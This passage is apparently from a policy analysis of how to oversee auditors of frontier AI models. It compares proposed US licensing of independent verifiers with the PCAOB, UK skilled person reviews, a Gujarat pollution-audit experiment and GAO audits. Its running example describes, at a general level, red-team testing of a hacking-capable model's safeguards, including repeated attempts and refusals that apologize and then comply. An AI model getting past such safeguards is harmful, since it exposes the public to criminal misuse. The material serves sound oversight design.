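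Its sponsors then put a revised licensing scheme into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

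The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. It also limits the IVO requirement to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need a yearly compliance audit, but any competent and independent third party could do it without a license, so only some auditors would be supervised.

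Either bill would displace the Illinois audit requirement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois Act among the state laws the FRONTIER Act is aimed at.

### What the draft lacks

The June draft would give CAISI some of the PCAOB's powers, but its main omission is regular inspection of the auditors.

| | PCAOB | CAISI under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
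| Leadership | Five members, appointed by the SEC | One director, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Entry | Registers firms | Licenses IVOs after approving their methods and independence |
| Standards | Writes detailed auditing, ethics and quality-control standards | Sets minimum requirements; each IVO proposes its own tests |
| Inspection | Every one to three years | No required schedule; can request reports and supporting materials |
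| Investigation | Can demand documents and testimony | No stated power to demand testimony |
| Sanctions on auditors | From censure and fines to revocation | Suspension, revocation or other discipline; no stated power to fine |
| Publication | A report on each inspection | Summaries of combined findings |
| Funding | Levy on listed companies | Congressional appropriations and fees |
| Duration | Permanent | Three years unless Congress renews it |

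CAISI would have some advantages over the PCAOB. It would receive and review every audit report, and it could test models itself, whereas the PCAOB does not audit companies. The director could also write rules for overseeing IVOs, which might create an inspection program. But the director could instead choose only to issue licenses and file the reports.

The power to order extra audits comes closest to an inspection, since one permitted purpose is to "reproduce or validate" an earlier audit's findings. But the developer would hire the auditor, and the draft does not require a different auditor from the earlier audit's, so an IVO could check its own work unless CAISI's rules prevented it.

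Sarbanes-Oxley also bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. The draft contains neither rule and leaves such restrictions to CAISI, whose director must regulate conflicts of interest.

One clause could undermine the whole scheme. It bars governments from regulating certain organizations using information those organizations provide to CAISI. The clause covers organizations that can develop or evaluate advanced AI, which would include both developers and IVOs. Read literally, it could stop CAISI from using an IVO's files to discipline that IVO. A court might well decide that the more specific licensing provisions override the clause, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding an exception.

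### Inspecting an AI auditor's file

Suppose a board with powers like the PCAOB's inspects an IVO that has approved a new model's safeguards against hacking. According to the IVO's file, it made 300 harmful requests and the model refused 297. Two experts then spent 40 hours trying to get around the safeguards and failed.

The inspectors would first check which version of the model the IVO had tested. They would find that it dated from three weeks before the release, and that the developer had trained the model further after the test. They would then rerun a sample of the requests on the version that customers received.

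Auditors would make each request many times, because a model can refuse once and comply the next time. If a model complies on 5% of attempts, a single try will miss the weakness 95% of the time. Twenty tries would catch it about 64% of the time, and 60 tries about 95%. Testing 50 requests 60 times each takes 3,000 runs, which a computer can do without much human help.

The inspectors would read some of the answers the IVO had marked as refusals, to check whether the model had apologized and then written the code anyway. Repeating the experts' 40-hour attack would cost more, so the inspectors might instead read the logs and have different people try a shorter attack. They would also ask who decided that 40 hours was enough, and whether anyone at the developer had pressed for that figure.

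Testing the wrong version would be a clear deficiency, unless the IVO had good evidence that the extra training made no difference. Trying each request only once would also be a deficiency if the board's standards or the IVO's approved plan required repeated attempts. Failing to foresee a new kind of attack invented a month after the IVO signed would not normally be a deficiency, because the inspectors would judge the IVO's work by the evidence it had or should have had when it signed.

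The IVO could respond and would then have to do the missing tests. If the safeguards failed, it would need to warn the developer and the government. Under the June draft, the IVO would have seven days to report that its earlier conclusion no longer held. The board could publish the deficiency without explaining how to break the safeguards, and give the IVO a year to improve its quality controls. If the same problem turned up in later inspections, the board could fine the IVO, stop it from taking new clients or, eventually, disqualify it.

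An AI inspector could rerun last year's test if the developer has kept the model, an advantage over inspectors who check accountants, who can't go back and count last year's inventory. The June draft requires developers and IVOs to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not clearly require them to keep the model version the IVO tested. It also gives CAISI no clear right to run that version itself.

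### Few developers and few auditors

The PCAOB oversees firms that audit thousands of companies, so checking a sample of their audits saves a great deal of work. If ten AI developers each had two audits a year, a board could review all 20. But a government that could recheck 20 audits of frontier models might be able to do many of those audits itself.

Trahan's office replies that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same new technology as the developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and government review. The office's argument is strongest where private firms already employ people whom the government cannot hire, but it is weaker support for having those people work for a firm that the developer selects.

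Losing one client could ruin an auditor that has so few. An IVO that earns half its income from one developer has more to lose from a critical report than a large accounting firm with hundreds of clients. The board also could not protect confidentiality in the usual way, by omitting clients' names from its reports. If an IVO had only two clients, readers could easily guess which one the inspectors meant.

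### Unsettled standards

The PCAOB adopted standards that accountants had developed over decades of practice. A new AI board would have far less to adopt. It would struggle to discipline an auditor for stopping after 40 hours if no one had decided how many hours were enough. A court might also object to a rule the board wrote after the audit.

Manheim and colleagues would answer that unsettled standards are a reason to create a board, because someone has to keep revising them. Supporters of the federal bills trust competition more. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing any single testing method in law and for letting the government revoke a license when an auditor's work fails in practice. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing auditors to writing detailed technical standards into a statute. Fathom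 has an interest in the success of IVOs. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by one of its staff, credits the group with developing the model.

Results are a poor way to compare auditors of catastrophic risk, because catastrophes should be rare. An IVO might do careless work for years before a disaster exposed it, and a disaster could also follow careful work. Smaller incidents, which both bills require developers to report, would provide some evidence. Between incidents, a board would still need to look at how the auditors worked. Flexible methods make sense when the science changes every few months, but the board's review would require at least some shared standards.

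### When a board cannot afford to disqualify an auditor

The threat of disqualifying an auditor works only if another can take over its audits. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients could move to four other global firms. Regulators have since had reason to worry about losing one of those four. If there were only two or three licensed AI auditors, disqualifying one might leave its clients with no qualified auditor available, and every auditor would know that the board was reluctant to do it.

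The June draft makes this worse by requiring revocation where the PCAOB could choose a smaller penalty. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, CAISI would have to revoke the license even if the IVO had done careful work. A director who wanted to keep the IVO in business would have a reason not to find the protections inadequate. After a revocation, a developer that could not hire a replacement might face daily penalties for having no auditor.

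The FRONTIER Act would partly solve these problems. An IVO could keep its license if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. IVOs could subcontract specialist work, which would help a general audit firm that lacked, say, experts on biological weapons. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

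The requirement to hire an IVO would begin only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client. But a single IVO with room for only one client would be enough to start the one-year period for every developer covered at that point. The bill makes no similar allowance for later shortages, such as one caused by an IVO losing its license.

A board could reduce the danger by having more penalties to choose from. It might fine the firm, remove the people responsible, or bar the firm from new audits while letting it finish existing ones under supervision. The government could also keep enough of its own testers to cover an audit in an emergency, although that would lose some of the savings that make a board attractive.

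### The hacking model under a licensed auditor

Suppose the June draft is in force when the developer in the running example prepares to release its hacking model. The developer's IVO can ask for the internal test results, question the staff who called the safeguards adequate, and request a version with minimal safeguards. Because the IVO assesses the company continuously, it might learn about the model months before the release.

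If the IVO gets past a model's safeguards in an afternoon and concludes that its last favorable report no longer holds, it must tell CAISI within seven days. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, and can release the model in the meantime. The draft penalizes developers for avoiding or misreporting the audit, but not for getting a bad result.

The IVO might not treat the problem as a catastrophic risk, because the June draft has the same gap as the Illinois Act for cyberattacks directed by a criminal. The FRONTIER Act closes most of that gap by also covering help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available.

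The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop the release. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days after a full written finding. Breaking the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

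All of this depends on the IVO finding the weakness. If it tests the wrong version and approves the safeguards, a board might not inspect the file until months after the release. The board's inspectors could then order new tests and make the IVO improve its methods before the next model, but criminals could already have used the released one.

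## The case for reviews commissioned by the regulator

Licensing and inspecting auditors does not change who hires them. Under both federal bills, a developer would still pick its own IVO from the licensed firms. A regulator with concerns about a particular company could instead commission a review of it and set the questions itself. Supporters see this as a way to use private expertise without letting the company decide what the expert looks at. The regulator also needs fewer specialists of its own, since it can bring in a cryptographer for one review and a biologist for the next.

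The European Commission can appoint outside experts in a similar way when it evaluates an AI model. Britain's financial regulators have commissioned such reviews of banks, insurers and brokers for more than 20 years.

### How a skilled person review works

Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets either of two regulators obtain a report from an expert, called a "skilled person", on any matter about which it could demand information from the company. The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial companies treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

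The regulator can commission a review without proof that the company broke a rule. *Reports by skilled persons* (2019), a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, says the FCA may want a review to diagnose a problem, monitor a known risk, stop a risk from growing, or help remedy harm. Its examples include doubts about a company's internal audit department, signs of money laundering, and a company that cannot work out its own financial position. The FCA also considers whether it can trust the company to investigate itself, and whether its own staff have the expertise and time. If the FCA mainly wants evidence for punishing past misconduct, it will usually send its own investigators.

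The FCA can hire the reviewer itself or tell the company to do so. If the company hires the reviewer, the FCA must nominate or approve the choice, and it may offer a shortlist. The FCA may prefer to hire the reviewer itself when the matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several companies. In either case, it considers whether the reviewer has the right skills and is independent enough of the company. For instance, someone who helped build a computer system may be the wrong person to judge it. But the FCA can approve a company's existing financial auditor if that would save money.

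The company pays in both cases. When the FCA hires the reviewer, it recovers the cost from the company as a fee.

A reviewer hired by the company still has duties to the regulator. The contract must require the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA and to report any serious breach of the rules it suspects during the review. The contract must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The FCA can enforce these terms itself, and the company and the reviewer cannot change them without its consent. The company and its suppliers must give the reviewer all reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

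A reviewer hired by the FCA reports directly to it, while one hired by the company normally reports through the company, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the final version. The company can use its comments to correct mistakes or to press for softer wording. As a safeguard, the FCA can ask for any drafts the company saw, along with the reviewer's working papers, and can discuss the final report with the reviewer alone.

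Unlike the Attorney General in Illinois, the FCA decides what the report must cover and reads all of it.

### Thirty-one reviews in a year

The FCA commissioned 31 reviews in the year to March 2026, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The FCA hired the reviewer in five cases, and the company under review did so in the other 26. Twelve reviews concerned financial crime, and only one fell under technology and information management.

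Reviewers completed 19 reviews that year at a total cost of £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Costs varied widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) shows that three of the 19 cost about £625,000 in total, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

Only three of the 31 reviews concerned companies with a dedicated FCA supervision team, which the FCA assigns to those that could do the most damage. The FCA mostly uses the power to examine companies that it does not watch closely all year. Frontier developers are few and potentially very dangerous, so they are more like the companies with dedicated teams. For them, a commissioned review might work better as an addition to regular examination than as a replacement.

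The results of these reviews are hard for outsiders to see. In one recent case, reported by the trade body NPA, whistleblowers raised concerns about the competence of a company's leaders and its treatment of consumers. The FCA ordered a review, and the company took steps to meet its obligations. The published account omits the company's name and the reviewer's findings.

In 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the consultancy Promontory to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland's Global Restructuring Group had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment was widespread. The FCA published a summary, and a House of Commons committee published the full report in 2018. Later that year, the FCA concluded that its powers to punish misconduct did not apply, because most of the unit's work fell outside financial regulation.

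The case shows that an outside expert can establish facts that a powerful company would rather not disclose. But the review took more than two years, and in that time a frontier developer might release several generations of models. The regulator also lacked the legal power to punish the conduct the reviewer found.

### Online platforms and personal data

Parliament has since given similar powers to two regulators that deal with technology companies.

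Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which covers social media, search engines and some other services. It can commission a report when it suspects a provider is breaking its duties, or when it wants to understand the risk that one will. As in finance, Ofcom can appoint the reviewer or make the provider appoint one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. The provider pays the reviewer directly. The provider's current and former employees and other internet companies must help the reviewer.

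The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes one kind of review compulsory. Before Ofcom can order a platform to use approved software to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse, it must itself appoint a skilled person and get a report from them. Ofcom was still preparing guidance on these orders in November 2025, according to its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025).

Ofcom does not appear to have used its skilled person power on an AI system. It had an obvious opportunity in January 2026, when it began investigating whether X had done enough to stop people using the Grok chatbot to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. That investigation was still open in mid-October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom reported gathering extensive information using its formal powers, but did not mention a skilled person.

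The Act also leaves out some chatbots, as Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February. The law firm Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom cannot commission a review of such a chatbot, even if its other abilities are dangerous.

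The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, gained a similar power under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Commissioner can require an organization to commission a report from an "approved person". *Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the Act, lets the Commissioner specify the report's contents, form and deadline, and makes the organization pay for it. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) gives the example of a technical report for an investigation that depends on how a particular encryption system works.

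Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025), a law firm's commentary, compares the power to section 166. The organization normally proposes the expert, and the Commissioner can reject the proposal. Both the organization and the Commissioner receive the report.

This power took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commissioner has used it yet, on AI or anything else. The power could suit questions such as whether a model has memorized people's medical records, but the Commissioner could not use it to investigate whether a model can hack a power station.

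### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence for changing who hires and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

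Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements and made up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half under new rules for two years, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

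- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant paid nothing and could not bargain.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

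Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of this kind by 80%. Better auditors do not seem to explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them.

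Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

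The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

A commissioned review reproduces only some of this treatment, and how much depends on who hires the reviewer.

| Gujarat | Review when the FCA hires | Review when the company hires |
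|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign the auditor at random | The FCA chooses the reviewer | The company usually proposes a reviewer and the FCA approves |
| Flat fee from a central fund | The FCA pays and charges the company | The company pays the reviewer |
| Another team repeats 20% of readings | No routine repeat; the FCA can ask for working papers | No routine repeat; the FCA can ask for working papers |
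| More accurate auditors earn more | No equivalent | No equivalent |

When the FCA hires the reviewer, it comes close to the first two parts. But companies hired the reviewer in 26 of the 31 reviews last year, and in all eight that the FCA commissioned between April and June 2026, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. The more common version therefore keeps much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the FCA's veto and its direct contact with the reviewer improve on it.

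It is also unclear how well the first two parts would work alone, because Duflo and colleagues tested the package as a whole. They expected its parts to depend on one another. Without backchecks, for example, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

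An AI regulator could copy the backchecks by paying another team to repeat a sample of the reviewer's tests on the same version of the model. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Two honest teams should get similar numbers when they measure the same chimney, but their results might differ when they attack the same safeguards, because one team may have a better idea. A bonus for matching the other team could discourage the unusual attacks that are most worth finding.

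### Federal research centers as reviewers

The United States already has expert organizations that depend on the government for their income, called federally funded research and development centers. Universities and other outside organizations run them under long-term agreements with a federal agency. One is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers for NASA. Because the centers are not government offices, they can hire outside the civil service rules and compete better for technical staff.

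The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes that such centers assess frontier AI. It responds to Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The paper warns that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

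The proposal would have the Defense Department designate qualified centers as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income and have no stake in which models the government singles out. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal use.

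This separates the reviewer from the company more than section 166 does, because the developer neither hires nor pays the reviewer. But it does not ensure independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that relies on Defense contracts would be checking a judgment by one of its sponsor's agencies. Publishing a summary of any disagreement might help, but much of the evidence would be classified.

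The existing centers also may not be ready for the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate proposal, argues that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense needs and does not do the comprehensive testing of frontier models that the Commerce Department requires. It recommends a new center under Commerce. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, an example of a larger center, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, so a government that wanted assessors next year would have to start with the existing ones.

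### Cost, conflicts of interest and secrecy

A £2.5 million review is a heavy burden for a small company, and because the regulator doesn't pay for reviews, it could be tempted to commission too many. But under its rules, the FCA has to consider the cost and any cheaper alternatives, and 31 reviews a year is not many for a regulator that oversees tens of thousands of companies. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, because the average review would cost less than 1% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to need an audit in Illinois. If a release had to wait for the report, the delay might cost them more than the fee.

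Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem, because a reviewer may also want the company's other business. On its web page *Skilled Persons (s166) Reviews*, the accounting firm Forvis Mazars advertises itself to companies as a "preferred supplier" for reviews, and also offers to help companies through reviews by other firms, to "limit the impact". Selling both services is not improper, but it gives a firm reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews.

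Defenders can point to the FCA's conflict checks and its power to hire the reviewer directly. The simplest remedy would be to use that power every time. An AI regulator could also bar reviewers from selling other services to the developer for a few years, and withhold part of the fee until another team had checked a sample of the work.

Bans like these are easier to impose when there are plenty of reviewers. Even in a country with a huge financial services industry, only 11 firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews. Far fewer people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to, so a regulator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might have no reviewers left.

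But a regulator would need only a few reviewers at a time, and could assemble a team from several places. It could, for example, put a university security researcher in charge of former industry staff. The FCA keeps a panel of firms covering 12 subject areas that it can hire directly. With a panel like this, an AI regulator could check for conflicts of interest and arrange security clearances before an emergency. The research centers would add people who do not depend on developers for work.

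Outsiders will find it hard to judge any of this, because the law restricts what a reviewer may disclose. The FCA publishes the number, subjects and cost of its reviews, but these figures don't show how often reviewers found a serious problem or whether the companies fixed it. The public therefore cannot check whether the reviews are worth the £47.6 million they cost, though the FCA may know that they are.

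The usual reasons for keeping a review secret are to encourage frankness and to protect the model's safeguards. Neither rules out a short public summary that gives the question, the reviewer's name, the main conclusion and what the company agreed to change. Parliament's publication of the Royal Bank of Scotland report suggests that legislators will sometimes insist on much fuller disclosure.

### The hacking model under a commissioned reviewer

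Suppose Britain had an AI regulator with powers like those in section 166, and the developer of the hacking model told it about the release six weeks in advance. The regulator's own staff might doubt the claim that the safeguards are adequate but lack the skills to test it.

The regulator could then order a review with a three-week deadline. It would do better to ask something specific, such as how long a skilled team needs to get working attack code from the release version and whether the company's monitoring detects the attempt, than to ask whether the safeguards are adequate. Since the matter is urgent and sensitive, the regulator would hire the reviewer from its own panel. The developer would have to provide both versions of the model, its internal test results and access to the staff who approved the safeguards. If another company had built the filters, that company would have to help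 too.

If the reviewer got past the safeguards in an afternoon, the regulator could hear about it the same day. A second team could repeat a sample of the attacks to confirm the result. A section 166 review produces only a report, so the regulator would need a separate power to delay the release, like the FCA's power to restrict a financial company's business when a review finds something alarming.

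If the developer hired the reviewer, it might propose a consultancy that already sells it security services. The regulator could refuse. If the regulator approved, the developer would probably see the report before the regulator does and could argue that what experts did in an afternoon is weak evidence of what ordinary criminals could do. The regulator could ask for the earlier drafts to see whether the consultancy had softened its conclusion.

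No British regulator can commission this review today. Ofcom can ask only about a service's duties under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner only about data protection. The financial regulators have an indirect route if a British bank buys the model, because the bank's suppliers must give reasonable help to a reviewer (a "skilled person") examining the bank's use of it. The reviewer could ask the developer for its test results, although a court order might be hard to enforce against an American company. Because the review would be about the bank, it might not cover what a criminal could do with the same model.

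## The case for auditors who answer to the legislature

A regulator that commissions a review of an AI company decides what to ask, reads the answer and chooses how much the public learns. If it asks the wrong question or ignores an alarming answer, outsiders may never find out. Government testers and oversight boards can hide their mistakes in the same way. Supporters of a legislative auditor therefore want someone outside the executive branch to check the overseers.

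In most countries, a supreme audit institution, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), already audits public spending and answers to the legislature. Besides checking accounts, much of these institutions' work is assessing whether government programs do what they are supposed to do. They could assess an AI testing program in the same way.

### What protects a public auditor

The international association of these auditors, INTOSAI, adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977. It holds that auditors can do their work objectively only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and protected from outside influence. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned this into eight principles, including secure tenure, access to information and the freedom to publish. Neither declaration is a treaty, so a government can ignore them without breaking international law.

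The GAO has some of these protections in a strong form. The president cannot remove the comptroller general, who heads the office (Goldsmith 2026, *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*). But the GAO has less control over its own program than the Mexico Declaration recommends. According to the GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, 96% of the resources it spent on audits and similar work in fiscal 2025 went to work that Congress had requested or required.

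| Protection | The GAO's version |
|---|---|
| Secure tenure | One 15-year term; removal only by impeachment or, for listed causes such as neglect of duty, by a joint resolution of Congress |
| Choice of audits | Can start its own, but nearly all its work comes from Congress |
| Access to information | Legal right to most agency records; can sue an agency that refuses |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes most reports; cannot release classified material |
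| Follow-up | Tracks its recommendations, but agencies do not have to adopt them |
| Money | Congress votes on the budget every year |

### Audits of the government's own AI

Public auditors have examined governments' own use of AI for several years. In 2020, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which they later updated. It covers the life of a system, from choosing training data to monitoring the system in daily use, and suggests questions for auditors to ask at each stage.

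In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Only three met all of its basic requirements for governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime would occur. Another agency relied on a supplier's algorithm to assess passport photos and could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged them correctly. The court found this weakness in the use of a private product by questioning the government customer.

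In 2021 the GAO published an AI accountability framework with four parts, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each part lists good practices, questions for the agency, and procedures an auditor can follow, such as checking whether the agency documented where its data came from. The GAO wrote it for "federal agencies and other entities", so a private auditor could use it too.

More recent GAO work has looked across the government. In July 2025 the office reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. For another report, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, GAO used a panel of experts to identify ten privacy challenges. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, fully addressed only two of them and did not clearly explain how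 agencies should audit their AI systems.

Federal agencies use AI in far more ways than the auditors can examine. They reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026). Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to want audits.

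This experience applies only partly to frontier models. The Dutch auditors checked whether an agency was using an algorithm fairly and lawfully, and did not have to determine whether a model could hack into a power station.

### Auditing the agency that tests private models

A legislative auditor could instead examine the public agency that tests AI models, which may have good reason to keep its failures quiet. The agency might approve a model after testing the wrong version, or soften a finding because a senior official wanted good news. An auditor could catch both problems without being better than the agency at attacking models, because it would mostly need to read the test logs, question the testers and find out whether anyone acted on the results.

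US banking offers a precedent. Under a 1978 law, the GAO audits bank supervisors and can read their files on individual banks. Its staff can examine an open bank on site only if the supervisor agrees in writing, and they may not disclose information that identifies an open bank. The GAO published its first findings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank about seven weeks after they failed in March 2023. It reported that supervisors had noticed problems at both banks but had not stepped up their response in time.

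AI testing has no such arrangement. Critics of Executive Order 14409, the basis for the National Security Agency's review of models' hacking ability, object that the order gives the GAO no role. That omission matters less because the GAO can already audit most federal programs if a congressional committee asks.

Getting the records could be harder. The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and a president might try to put the agency's model testing in that category. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the GAO as the program's auditor and guaranteeing GAO staff with security clearances access to the test results.

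The draft Great American AI Act would not do this. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists three GAO reports, on federal rules that hold back AI innovation, the security of model weights and open-source software, and liquid cooling for data centers. It mentions no GAO audit of CAISI's testing or of its licensing of private auditors. The later FRONTIER Act comes closer because it would have GAO report yearly on the licensed auditors.

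### The law needed to audit developers directly

Supreme audit institutions audit the use of public money and public powers, and a frontier developer may have little of either. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon usually has to let the GAO see records of that contract and interview employees about it, but that right doesn't cover everything the company knows about the model. The comptroller general can also subpoena private records, but generally only if another law or the company's own agreement already entitles the GAO to see them.

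Congress would therefore have to create a new right of access. The law would need to specify which developers it covered and whether auditors could examine weights, internal test results and unreleased models. It would also need strict confidentiality rules, because the GAO normally publishes what it finds.

Even then, the GAO could not enforce its findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive power to the comptroller general, because Congress can remove that official. The GAO could report that a model was dangerous, but someone else would have to fine the developer or stop the release.

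If the GAO audited AI developers directly, a president who favored a developer could not order the auditors to go easy on it. But nearly all of the GAO's work comes from Congress, so a committee chair could send auditors to a company the chair disliked, or never request an audit of one the chair liked. If the GAO tested models itself, it would also be badly placed to judge whether government testing worked. Auditing the government's testers would make better use of the GAO's independence, and Congress would have to change much less law.

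### Who leads the GAO

The most important test of the GAO's protections since 2025 has been a dispute over impoundment, which means withholding money that Congress has voted to spend. The GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration withheld funds illegally, and OMB rejects those findings.

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown has led the office since December 30, according to the GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. A 1980 law calls for a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates for the permanent post to the president.

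The commission has never guaranteed agreement. Its Republican and Democratic members sent Bill Clinton separate lists, and he chose David Walker, who was on both. But Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations altogether in November 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could submit their own list.

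President Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to head the GAO. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented to propose a top OMB official for the job. Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’ Trump’s GAO pick vows to oversee*, report that Ueland has denied he would act for the White House. Some Republicans regard the existing GAO as biased toward Democrats, and OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called it "hyper partisan".

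If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until 2041. As Goldsmith points out, the comptroller general decides which investigations get resources and whether the GAO sues over impoundment. In this case, the safeguard on choosing the comptroller general was the first to fail. That choice matters more because the term is long, and the protections that stop a president from firing an honest auditor would also protect a biased one.

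The nomination has met resistance in the Senate. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the committee approved Ueland on December 1, but Republican Senator Thom Tillis refused to let the Senate confirm him in a single vote with other nominees. According to *GAO Watchdog* (Anderson, 2026), the committee voted 8–7 along party lines, and Senate leaders then left Ueland out of the group. He now needs a separate vote, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

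### Its budget and its access to records

Congress has so far protected the GAO's budget from the deepest cuts. A House bill would have halved it to $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025), but Congress kept it at $811.9 million. Roll Call reported that a House committee voted for $611.9 million for fiscal 2027. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, estimated that the cut could eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. By November, a new version of the bill proposed raising the budget by nearly 6% instead, according to Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

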